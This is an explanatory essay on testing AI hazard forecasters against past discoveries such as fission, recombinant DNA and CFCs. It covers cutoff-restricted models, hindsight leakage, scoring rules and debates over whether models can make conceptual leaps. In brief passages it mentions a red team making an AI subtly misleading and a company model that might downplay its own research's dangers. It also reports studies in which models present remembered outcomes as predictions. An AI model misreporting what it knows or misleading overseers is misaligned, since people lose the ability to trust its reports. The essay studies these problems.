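# Testing AI forecasts of research hazards on past discoveries

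## What it means to test a hazard forecaster on the past

A hazard forecaster is a person, a model or a model-based system that estimates how likely a line of research is to lead to large-scale harm. Some people hope that AI systems, especially the large language models behind today's chatbots, could make such estimates before anyone pursues the research. A backtest is one way to check whether their estimates can be trusted. The tester gives the forecaster only the information available at a past date, asks where a line of research will lead, and scores the answer against what happened. The usual examples are nuclear fission, which led to the atomic bomb; recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, which alarmed some of the biologists who developed it; and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and spray-can propellants that turned out to destroy ozone in the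 upper atmosphere.

Testers use past discoveries because testing forecasts of future ones is slow. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments, some of them about nuclear proliferation, that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997. The last of those came due in 2022. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also looked for old forecasts because a proper forward-looking experiment would take at least ten years to return each result, as it explains in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

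Waiting to see what happens may not show whether a forecast was right if people act on it. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that some line of virology will end in a pandemic, the funders withdraw, and no pandemic comes. The outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right. Karger and colleagues concede that nobody can objectively resolve claims about what a policy would have prevented. A backtest avoids part of this problem, because nobody in 1938 heard the model's warning, so it cannot have changed the outcome. But people at the time had warnings of their own, and sometimes acted on them. Biologists took precautions with early recombinant DNA work, and the absence of a disaster afterwards could mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the precautions worked.

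Human experts cannot take this test because, as FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* observes, people cannot selectively forget. A trader who knows the result of the Brexit vote cannot reliably say what they would have done before it. A language model could perhaps be tested this way if the testers can keep later knowledge from it.

### Three questions inside "was it foreseeable?"

People who ask whether a disaster was foreseeable usually have several things in mind at once. It helps to give them names:

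- **The discovery question:** would anyone make the discovery, and by when?
- **The danger question:** if someone made it, would it lead to large-scale harm?
- **The action question:** would a warning have justified doing anything about it?

The probability of harm by a given route is the answer to the discovery question (how likely the discovery is) times the answer to the danger question (how likely harm is if the discovery is made). A forecaster who answers 10% and 50% gets 5% overall, as does one who answers 50% and 10%. They should give different advice, because the first thinks the discovery is unlikely but dangerous, while the second thinks it is as likely as not but probably harmless. A test that records only the 5% can't be used to distinguish them.

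The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists can predict neither their findings nor what will follow from them, a position known as "double unpredictability". Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, reviewing John Forge's book *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), report that Forge rejects the claim about findings. Laboratory work relies on nuclei, atoms and viruses behaving predictably, and patent applicants have to foresee uses for what they have made. Forge accepts more of the claim about consequences, especially where several streams of research converge, and concludes that scientists can see where their work will lead sometimes but not always. A backtest is an attempt to measure how often this is possible.

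Researchers already test the prediction of discoveries separately from the prediction of hazards. *PreScience* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether an AI system given the scientific record up to a fixed date can predict what comes next. Good performance on this test could still reveal little about danger. It also doesn't settle how the predictions should be used. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether systems that predict discoveries can and should help set research agendas.

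Whether to act on a forecast also depends on values and on the harms and benefits at stake. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that research becomes reckless when the harm is too severe and too probable for the potential benefits to compensate. Karger and colleagues supply a quantity for that weighing, the probability of the catastrophe without a given policy minus its probability with the policy. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk, and the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, including the lost benefits of the research it delays. The precaution is then worth taking at any probability of harm above 0.2%, because 0.2% times one half times 1,000 equals 1. A forecaster who put the harm at 1% could therefore look badly wrong when it happened and still have given a warning worth acting on.

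Karger and colleagues want to keep the forecast separate from the threshold. Forecasters should report what they believe, and policy-makers should then apply their own judgment of costs. If policy-makers ignore any risk below 1%, the remedy is to educate them rather than inflate the forecast.

We can define an outcome as "foreseeable" at date *t* if a given forecaster, working only from a given body of literature written before *t* and getting no hint from the question, puts its probability above a given threshold for action. Whoever uses this definition has to specify the forecaster, the literature, the date and the threshold. For example, they have to decide whether the literature includes laboratory notebooks and secret reports or only journals, and whether the threshold is 0.2% or 50%.

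The choice of forecaster matters just as much. Douglas borrows from negligence law and asks what a reasonable member of the scientific community should have foreseen. She expects this to be easier to establish for scientists than for the general public, because scientists routinely discuss the implications of their work, often in print. A language model sets a different standard because it may have been trained on the chemistry, meteorology and foreign-language journals of its period, a combination no reasonable chemist had read. If such a model predicts a disaster, that suggests the evidence was in the literature of the time, but it doesn't establish whether scientists were negligent in missing it.

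### The test, step by step

To test a forecaster on the past, the tester chooses a case and a cutoff date for the literature the forecaster can use. The date must be late enough that the literature offers something to reason from, but early enough that the forecaster can't just repeat a published warning. The tester also sets the case label, which is the outcome used to score the forecast, such as "this research led to a weapon". The label needs to specify how much harm, by what year and by what route. Open Philanthropy found that many historical forecasts were too imprecise to assess, and that even a precise one can be impossible to check if the necessary records are missing or untrustworthy.

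**Restricting the model.** A knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing is supposed to have entered a model's training data, and a knowledge-cutoff model is any model restricted to information from before a chosen date. One way to get such a model is to instruct a modern model to use only what people knew at the time, or to train it further to answer that way. The other is to train a model from scratch only on text written before the date, which the AI researcher Owain Evans calls a vintage model in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters and a corpus that ends in 1930. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses "simulated ignorance" for a modern model under instruction and "true ignorance" for a model that was never trained on the later facts.

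Information from after a model's cutoff date can still reach it through its training data, documents it retrieves or later tuning. This is called temporal leakage. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) adds that a stated cutoff describes the training data rather than what the model retains, and that a model's own account of where its knowledge ends can be wrong.

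If the model may look things up, the tester must also limit its search to documents from before the forecast date. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. It replays questions whose answers are now known and lets the model search a fixed archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, with software checking the timestamp of every document before the model sees it. FutureSearch stores 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when the question is asked. Nobody stored documents this way in 1938, so for the historical cases the tester must date the documents afterwards. Mistaking an old document for a newer one only deprives the model of some evidence, as the research group Forethought notes in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), whereas a later document included by mistake may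 reveal the answer.

Logical leakage occurs when the choice or wording of a question gives away its answer, even to a forecaster who knows nothing of events after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues illustrate it with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. They recommend using only questions for which the tester could by now have verified every possible answer. Questions about old discoveries easily meet this condition, since a deadline such as "within thirty years of 1938" passed long ago.

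The choice of topic can also give away the answer, though more subtly. Asking about uranium, out of all the physics under way in 1938, hints that it turned out to matter. Wording such as "could this be used to make a bomb?" is worse, because it supplies the mechanism that the forecaster was meant to find. A better design asks the same neutral question about many lines of research from the same period, for example whether the work will cause 10,000 deaths or comparable damage within thirty years.

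**Adding control cases.** Most of those lines should be control cases, meaning research that led to no large-scale harm. A test made only of famous disasters would reward a forecaster that always predicts harm. Ye and colleagues had the opposite imbalance. Of the 3,427 resolved markets in their pool, 83% had ended in "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored fairly well. They cut the set down to 106 markets that ended in "yes" and 110 that ended in "no".

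A balanced test set measures whether a forecaster can tell dangerous lines of research from harmless ones, but not how often its alarms would be correct in ordinary use. Suppose a forecaster flags nine in ten dangerous lines and one in ten harmless ones. In a balanced set, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one line in a thousand is dangerous, then among 10,000 lines it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

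In *Hindcast*, each model receives the question, the rules for resolving it and the cutoff date, and returns a probability with a short rationale. Ye and colleagues average the scores over five runs. A hazard test should also require separate probabilities for the discovery and for harm given the discovery, and an explanation of how the harm would come about.

### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. (Karger and colleagues use a doubled version that runs from 0 to 2, so scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them.)

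Suppose a test has two harmful cases and two controls, and forecasts are scored by mean squared error, so lower is better. A careful forecaster who gives the harmful cases a 0.7 probability of harm and the controls 0.3 scores 0.09. An alarmist who gives every case 0.9 scores 0.01 on each harmful case and 0.81 on each control, for an average of 0.41. Without the controls, the alarmist would beat the careful forecaster, 0.01 to 0.09.

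Squaring the error also means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster's choice of *p* affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives fifty lines of research a 0.2 probability of leading to harm and about ten do, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is desirable but insufficient on its own. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the next pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners,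 including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five front-runners won when the stated probabilities implied one in ten. The informed forecaster does get a better (lower) Brier score, but the difference is small, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

That narrow margin points to a weakness of the Brier score for hazards, which are mostly rare. If a catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.9998. The penalties are nearly the same, although only the 1% forecast would have triggered the precaution at the 0.2% threshold from earlier. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is about −4.6 for the 1% forecast, −9.2 for the 0.01% forecast, and minus infinity for a forecast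 of zero. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, which seems right for hazards as well.

None of these numbers measures whether the forecaster understood the danger. Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong about the outcome yet right about what drives it. Suppose a model in 1930 gives CFCs a 70% chance of large-scale harm because the gases might poison people in their kitchens. The forecast earns a good Brier score of 0.09, but the warning would have led chemists to test for toxicity, which would not have protected the ozone layer. The tester should therefore also grade the stated mechanism against a list of causal steps written before seeing any answers. For CFCs, the steps might be that the gas survives long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, breaks down there, and causes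 the loss of ozone. Checking the reasons also helps to detect leakage, because a rationale that uses a term coined after the forecast date reveals that the model had later information.

Karger and colleagues propose scoring an explanation by showing it to other forecasters and measuring how much their scores improve. If a reader raises their forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 for an event that then happens, their squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the explanation gets a score of 0.20. In a backtest, the readers would need the same cutoff as the writer, or they would judge the explanation with hindsight.

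### Moving the date

Much of the interest is in when a forecaster's verdict changes, and finding that out takes more than one cutoff. Ye and colleagues rerun some of their models with the cutoff a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each market's life. For research hazards, the cutoffs would be years apart. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models trained from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913, long before the discovery of fission, and 1946, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

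Asking each model in such a family the same question gives a curve of probability against date. The warning comes when the curve crosses the threshold for action, and the time from then until the harm is how long people would have had to respond. The controls need their own curves, in case later models give higher probabilities of harm for every question. An estimate for an atomic bomb that rises as knowledge of nuclear physics accumulates looks like forecasting, but if the estimate is already high in 1913, nearly two decades before the neutron was discovered, leakage is the more likely explanation.

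## Two views of what such a test can show

Supporters and skeptics of backtests mostly argue about forecasts and inventions in general. Few mention dangerous research, so applying their arguments to an AI that forecasts research hazards requires some extrapolation.

### The case for testing on history

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans points out that language models first learn to imitate text, which is different from learning to say true things or propose scientific laws. Evans argues that an AI system for forming accurate beliefs therefore needs gold-standard examples, meaning examples of the task done well, for both training and testing. People can supply some by grading the system's answers, but they may struggle to judge a scientific proposal. An algorithm can grade moves in a board game because the rules determine who wins. For forecasts and inventions, Evans turns to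 history, since we already know which forecasts came true and which ideas worked.

This reasoning seems to apply well to forecasts of research hazards. There are no fixed rules for deciding whether a line of research is dangerous, and the experts who could judge a warning are often the people doing the research.

Evans suggests several cutoffs. A model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the next five years, including the course of the COVID-19 pandemic once the first evidence was available. With a 1989 cutoff, it could try to reinvent the web, quantum computing, blockchains, behavioural economics and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With a 1600 cutoff, it could try to discover Newton's laws, probability theory and evolution. Evans would also give a model hints towards an idea and see whether it can fill in the rest. A hazard tester could do the same and count the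 hints a model needs before it gives a warning. That would be more informative than a pass or fail, though the tester would deliberately be giving the model some hindsight with each hint.

The inventions on Evans's list all turned out well. The forecasting examples include disasters, but Evans doesn't ask whether a line of research would cause one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a very hard version of the invention test. Levine and colleagues cite him asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. In a later version, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, the model gets only physics from before 1905 and the puzzling experimental results of the time, and has to produce special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly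 can't". He means this as a test of whether AI has reached human level, which is a separate question from whether anyone should act on its warnings.

Levine and colleagues want to test both invention and forecasting. They ask whether their vintage model could arrive at Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also ask how forecasting improves as models grow and how fast it decays as the horizon lengthens. As a first step, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to their model. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It's hard to infer much about the model's foresight from that curve, because a sentence about a satellite launch may be surprising only for its unfamiliar words, whatever probability the model would have given to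 space flight if asked.

Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, who both write about advanced AI, think good results on tests using past discoveries could help give virologists reason to believe a model that warns them against an experiment, though they ask for other things as well.

Finnveden, writing for Forethought, divides forecasts by how soon the outcome is known. For tomorrow's news, a model can learn from a huge number of questions. For events one to twelve months away there are fewer, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to apply lessons from shorter forecasts. A capable model trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or possibly 300 years would give them a "lab" for checking which kinds of reasoning work over longer periods. Finnveden wants the lessons in a form people can understand, such as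 whether arguments from analogy tend to work. People could apply a lesson like that to a hazard nobody has seen before and argue about whether it fits, which they couldn't do with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results.

Finnveden also thinks that an early record of accurate forecasts would later help people judge how much to trust AI systems. But he would have a red team (people playing the adversary) make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people taking its advice notice.

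Shulman describes a similar check in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Developers would look for a set of rules for good reasoning and test how well AI systems that follow them do on questions with known answers. The set should be small because a large one could contain the answers. The developers could ask whether such a system, given all the data available in 1900, would forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. If it did, they would have more reason to rely on the same rules for questions whose answers nobody can check yet.

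For trust, though, Shulman relies mainly on verification. Rival parties must be able to confirm, themselves or through people they trust, that a system is honest. He imagines computer scientists of the left and the right each training a model for predictive accuracy, inspecting its workings to find what it treats as true, and getting the same answer. Verification is hardest early on, when one company or country is ahead and doesn't want to hand over its model. A backtest can't replace verification in that case, because a company's model might do well on the physics of 1938 and still play down the dangers of the company's own research.

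### Zahavy's argument that models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that today's language models could not invent general relativity from what Einstein knew. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) borrows a diagram from one of Einstein's letters, in which discovery begins with experience, jumps to axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory), and then proceeds by logic to consequences that can be tested against experience. Zahavy asks what kind of reasoning could make the jump.

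Induction generalises from observations, so it would need observations that the old theory got wrong. Einstein had almost none. A body's gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, that the two are equal. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and might well have proposed a planet to explain the drift, as the astronomers did.

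Deduction derives consequences from axioms, so it can't supply the axioms it starts from. That leaves abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring an explanation of something surprising. Einstein imagined a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating a bodily experience, which language models can't do because they have only words. Simulated worlds in which a system can act might supply what they lack.

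Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might detect that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, or find the mistaken assumption that delayed Einstein by two years. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy also concedes that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. On this view, however, they can't invent an explanation that nobody has put into words.

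These concessions are a problem for the 1911 cutoff. Einstein published the equivalence principle in a review article in 1907, so a model with a complete library up to 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy thinks it couldn't invent. It would still have to find the mathematics of curved space, but Zahavy compares much of that work to the searching that AI systems already do. Moving the cutoff back to 1906 would make the test much harder. People who test hazard forecasts have the same problem, because moving the cutoff by a few years can determine whether the model has to produce the key idea itself or can find it in the library.

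### Which hazards need a new idea?

Zahavy's argument also applies to any harm that depends on a concept nobody has yet, though Zahavy doesn't discuss hazards. For example, a model with a 1900 cutoff would have to predict atomic bombs before anyone had described the atomic nucleus or a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus sets off others. It would have no past cases to generalise from, and it couldn't deduce such a weapon from the physics of the time. If Zahavy is right, the model has no way to foresee the danger, and a modern model has no way to foresee dangers that depend on concepts still to be discovered.

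Doubters could add that backtests will tend to hide this weakness. Testers choose cases whose mechanism they understand, and dates when there was already something in the literature to reason from, so they will leave out many of the hazards that seemed to arise without warning.

But the argument applies much less to the danger question than to the discovery question. A physicist who asked a model in early 1939 what might follow from fission would have supplied the new concept in the question. The model would only have to work out the consequences, and Zahavy thinks models can plausibly do that.

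Foreseeing some hazards requires no new concept. One group of researchers may know that a substance lasts for decades in the open air, and another may know that a similar substance does damage in a place the first could eventually reach. If nobody has read both literatures, connecting the two findings takes wide reading more than genius. Evans notes that someone could even train a language model on old Chinese and Western texts that no scholar of the time had read together.

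In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) defends a related claim against Zahavy, arguing that recognising the same structure in two different fields doesn't require a body, because a good diagram can show the match. In Farmer's main example, a model looked at a figure from gravitational-wave theory, proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method cosmologists use for mapping mass, and then verified the match. Farmer says that one such episode can refute the claim that models cannot do this, but can't establish how reliably they do it. The argument is less helpful for hazards, because Farmer's theory excludes hypotheses about causes, such as "this gas will damage that layer of the atmosphere".

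A warning can also be right before anyone has the concept needed to explain it. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible. But Snow had deaths to map, while a forecaster judging research before it begins has none and may have to rely on a base rate.

Suppose one in 200 lines of research has led to large-scale harm by some route. A forecaster with no idea of the mechanism can then give every new line a 0.5% chance of causing such harm. The precaution in the earlier example, with its threshold of 0.2%, would be worth taking for all 200 lines. If the precaution were ten times as burdensome, the threshold would rise to 2% and the base rate would justify it for none of them. Base rates can therefore support general precautions that impose little burden, but they can't help a funder decide which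 project to stop.

### Is there really a jump that models can't make?

Other critics dispute Zahavy's account of discovery itself. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by a largely deductive route. A model with a 1911 cutoff couldn't take this route, because Feynman started from quantum field theory, which physicists developed later. Still, the fact that someone first reached an idea by a leap doesn't show that nobody could have derived it.

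Balani and Panda themselves give the counterexample of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter and radiation exchange energy in discrete units. They argue that Planck was escaping a classical theory that predicted infinite energy, and needed no bodily experience to do it. But they doubt that language models could do the same. They reason that a false answer takes a model no more resources than a true one, so nothing forces it to give up a bad rule. They cite results in which models' uncertainty in choosing words stayed about the same as tasks got harder, while accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. That is a bad sign for calibration, although uncertainty in choosing words is different from the probability a model gives when asked for one.

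The history complicates Balani and Panda's argument. Planck already had a formula that fitted the measurements when he introduced the energy units to explain it, and Balani and Panda accept that physicists could fit the data without those units. Similarly, a forecaster may sometimes manage with a pattern that works and no explanation of why it does.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), prompted by *LLMs can't jump*, tries to measure the jump. It divides the jump into four steps and tests two of them, which are whether a model can abandon its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and whether it can then produce a correct one. Several models could. Whether a model can propose the constraints itself remains open. That question matters more for hazards, because working out a constraint, such as the fact that a gas survives for a century, is part of the forecaster's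 job.

AI's recent record in mathematics is a stronger challenge to Zahavy's side. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argues that the jump in mathematics consists of several separate abilities. AI systems do well when the problem already specifies what kind of object to look for, such as a counterexample or a better construction. Gangloff doubts that they could do what Évariste Galois did when he invented a new kind of object, the group, to explain why some equations have solutions of a certain form and others don't. Gangloff wrote this in August 2026, and in the following months AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

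Those proofs are strong evidence that recombination and search can get far beyond what people already know. They don't directly refute Zahavy, who had already conceded that models were mastering deduction and had tailored his proposal to the physical sciences. The systems also had modern knowledge and problems that mathematicians had already stated, whereas a hazard forecaster in a backtest has only older literature and, ideally, isn't told which danger to look for. Gangloff thinks that scoring candidates is the easy part and that current systems stall at choosing what to search over. If so, a model might do well when asked about a particular experiment but badly when asked which of a year's experiments should worry us.

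### What old print leaves out

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), three doctoral students, two in history and one in computer science, object to vintage models as evidence about the past. They criticise the model that Levine and colleagues released. Its training text seems to consist only of printed English, and they expect white, male and elite writers to dominate it. People never printed much of what they knew, libraries haven't digitised all printed material, and most of the handwritten sources they have digitised still lack transcriptions. Archives also preserve the records that powerful people chose to keep, so a gap can be evidence, but only to a reader trained to notice it. The students quote racist and sexist answers from the model and worry that casual users will take these for what everyone believed in 1930.

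Gaps in the training text matter for hazards when the early signs of harm were in a factory doctor's notes, a company's files or workers' complaints. If a model trained on published text misses such a danger, the tester can't conclude that nobody could have foreseen it. An English-only library could also leave out the idea that makes the 1911 test easier, because Einstein's 1907 article was in German.

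The criticism is weaker if the tester only wants to know what could be inferred from the scientific journals of 1930, because the model then doesn't need to represent everyone alive at the time. Levine and colleagues also say that adding other languages is a high priority.

The record can also make a model look better than it is. Evans observes that old data carries a "shadow of the future" because what we store depends on what we care about. If archivists have scanned more papers about uranium than about other metals because uranium turned out to matter, the number of those papers is a form of temporal leakage, even if every document is correctly dated. Outsiders can't check for this leakage because, as Polay and colleagues complain, the team hasn't released its training data. Polay and colleagues are also right that nobody has yet shown that the model can forecast.

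### Tests of discovery, but none of hazards

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can reproduce past discoveries. Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on text from before 1900 and gave it early problems in quantum physics and relativity. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes the results as flashes of insight without real understanding. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the field's own terms from landmark discoveries and test whether a model can reconstruct the solution.

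No one seems to have published a backtest of research hazards. Shulman comes close when he mentions nuclear weapons as a possible question, but he does so to warn about leakage. Finnveden suggests one reason for the gap: it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether they correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Results from discovery tests can't replace the missing results from tests of hazard forecasting, because a hazard forecaster also has to judge who would use a discovery, on what scale, and whether anyone would stop them. A model might work out the physics of a chain reaction but wrongly assume that no government would pay for a bomb, while a model that knew none of the physics might still expect governments to build ever larger bombs.

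Until someone runs the test, the two sides are likely to keep disagreeing about:

- Whether testers can keep hindsight out. Evans accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and thinks a very low level is good enough. With a model that has read modern text, doubters can always put a good score down to memory.
- Whether a model without hindsight can be capable enough. If the only clean models are weak ones, their failures tell us little about what a strong forecaster could have seen.
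- Whether the case labels are right. Evans treats history as a source of correct answers, but it records what happened, and people can still dispute whether a danger was real when precautions came first.
- How many independent cases there are. Shulman points out that we have only one history, and that its large events are connected. If developers adjust a model until it gets quantum mechanics right, they have partly given away the answer about nuclear weapons. The careers of a million workers would supply far more independent questions than a century of physics.
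- Whether success on the past carries over to new science. Shulman and Finnveden hope that general rules of reasoning will transfer. If Zahavy is right, a model could apply those rules perfectly and still miss a danger that depends on an idea nobody has had.

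## Whether models trained on today's text can set hindsight aside

The most capable language models were all trained on text about Hiroshima. To use one as a forecaster from 1938, a tester has to get it to answer without using knowledge of later events. Economists have studied this problem closely because they want to test models' forecasts against decades of old data, so most of the evidence concerns inflation and share prices rather than physics.

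### Skill and memory look the same

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that if a model saw an outcome in training, nobody can tell from its answers how well it would otherwise have forecast that outcome.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that turn a question into an answer. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on everything up to today, and θₜ the parameters the same training would have produced if the text had stopped at date *t*. The tester wants to know what a model with θₜ would answer, but only has θ and an instruction such as "use only what was known in 1938". If the answer is right, the model may have reasoned its way there as instructed, or the instruction may have failed and the model remembered the answer. Because both explanations fit the same answer, the model's skill is what econometricians call "non-identified", meaning that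 the tester can't determine a single value for it however many answers they collect.

Wrong answers are no easier to interpret, because a model trained on histories of physics has also learned what physicists believed in 1938 and may imitate their mistakes. If it gives a 5% chance of an atomic bomb by 1945, that could be an estimate from the literature of the time, or an imitation of a cautious physicist based on what it learned from the histories.

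Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that such answers carry zero information about what the θₜ model would have answered. That is true only if the tester assumes nothing about how instructions affect a model, but mild assumptions don't help much. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) assume that leakage can only improve a model's average score, but they still can't determine by how much. If the model's average Brier score on past questions is 0.05, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.05 to 1, and asking more questions doesn't narrow the range. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the test.

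Later knowledge wouldn't change the answer to some tasks, such as copying the dates out of a document. But according to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, a model asked to list the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 conference call with investors may pick out the ones that came true, because it has read about the 2008 crash. Hazard forecasting consists almost entirely of judgments that hindsight can influence in this way. Hindsight also limits how far testers can use modern models as assistants. If a modern model chooses which 1938 papers another forecaster gets to read, hindsight may influence its choice even though every paper is genuine.

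### Telling the model to ignore what came later

Models can remember many past outcomes, and they don't reliably ignore them when told to. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. When they asked it for monthly US unemployment rates since 1990, it was off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% is a rough figure because it covers at most six quarters, but the 98% is hard to explain as forecasting.

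Another safeguard is to ask the model whether it knows the outcome and keep only the questions where it claims not to. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, an October 2026 study whose authors include Lopez-Lira and Tang, tests this on 2,226 dated facts about US prices, interest rates and shares. Each question offered several values, listed once with a claim to know the answer and once as a guess. On the harder facts, which simple guessing rules couldn't get, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time, where chance was about 27%. But it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Among the harder facts from its training period that it claimed not to know, it got 75% right, compared with 33% for facts from after that period.

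Adding a past date to the question cut the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. For example, when the researchers set the date to the end of December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price a month later, GPT-5 chose an option that gave the correct price, $55.51, and described it as a prediction of an unknown outcome. A tester who looked only at the claims would have thought that the date had stopped GPT-5 from using hindsight. These were multiple-choice questions about numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that models may behave differently when they give probabilities or write freely, as a hazard forecaster would.

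In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) introduced a test for leakage that doesn't require knowing what a model would have forecast without hindsight. They gave a model the current US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked it to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One version of the question gave the true date, such as May 15, 2005, while the other dated the same numbers to February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would have had the same information both times, so its forecasts should have had the same distribution.

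The test covered 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per version, on three models that anyone can download, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed on all three statistics. The differences between versions were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures with their true date, the models mostly treated them as the start of a recession, but they gave more weight to inflation when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for 2008 often mentioned no forbidden event and read like sensible economics, so only the comparison with the 2030 version gave grounds for suspicion.

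Failing this test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. The cutoff was three years before the forecast date, so a model could fail by using events from those three years, and Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to anything after the forecast date. (In a second test, without the three-year gap, Qwen3 did cite the oil-price collapse of late 2008 in a forecast dated August 2008.) A model might also fail because it reacts to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the future date while allowing knowledge up to 2025, and the forecasts moved much less in most cases. For hazard forecasts, then, a well-argued explanation with no anachronisms isn't enough to show that the model had no hindsight.

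### Taking the names out

If the instruction doesn't work, the tester could try to make the case unrecognisable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of companies' calls with investors, then gave the remarks to GPT-4o. The model identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a text about production bottlenecks and order backlogs. It recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

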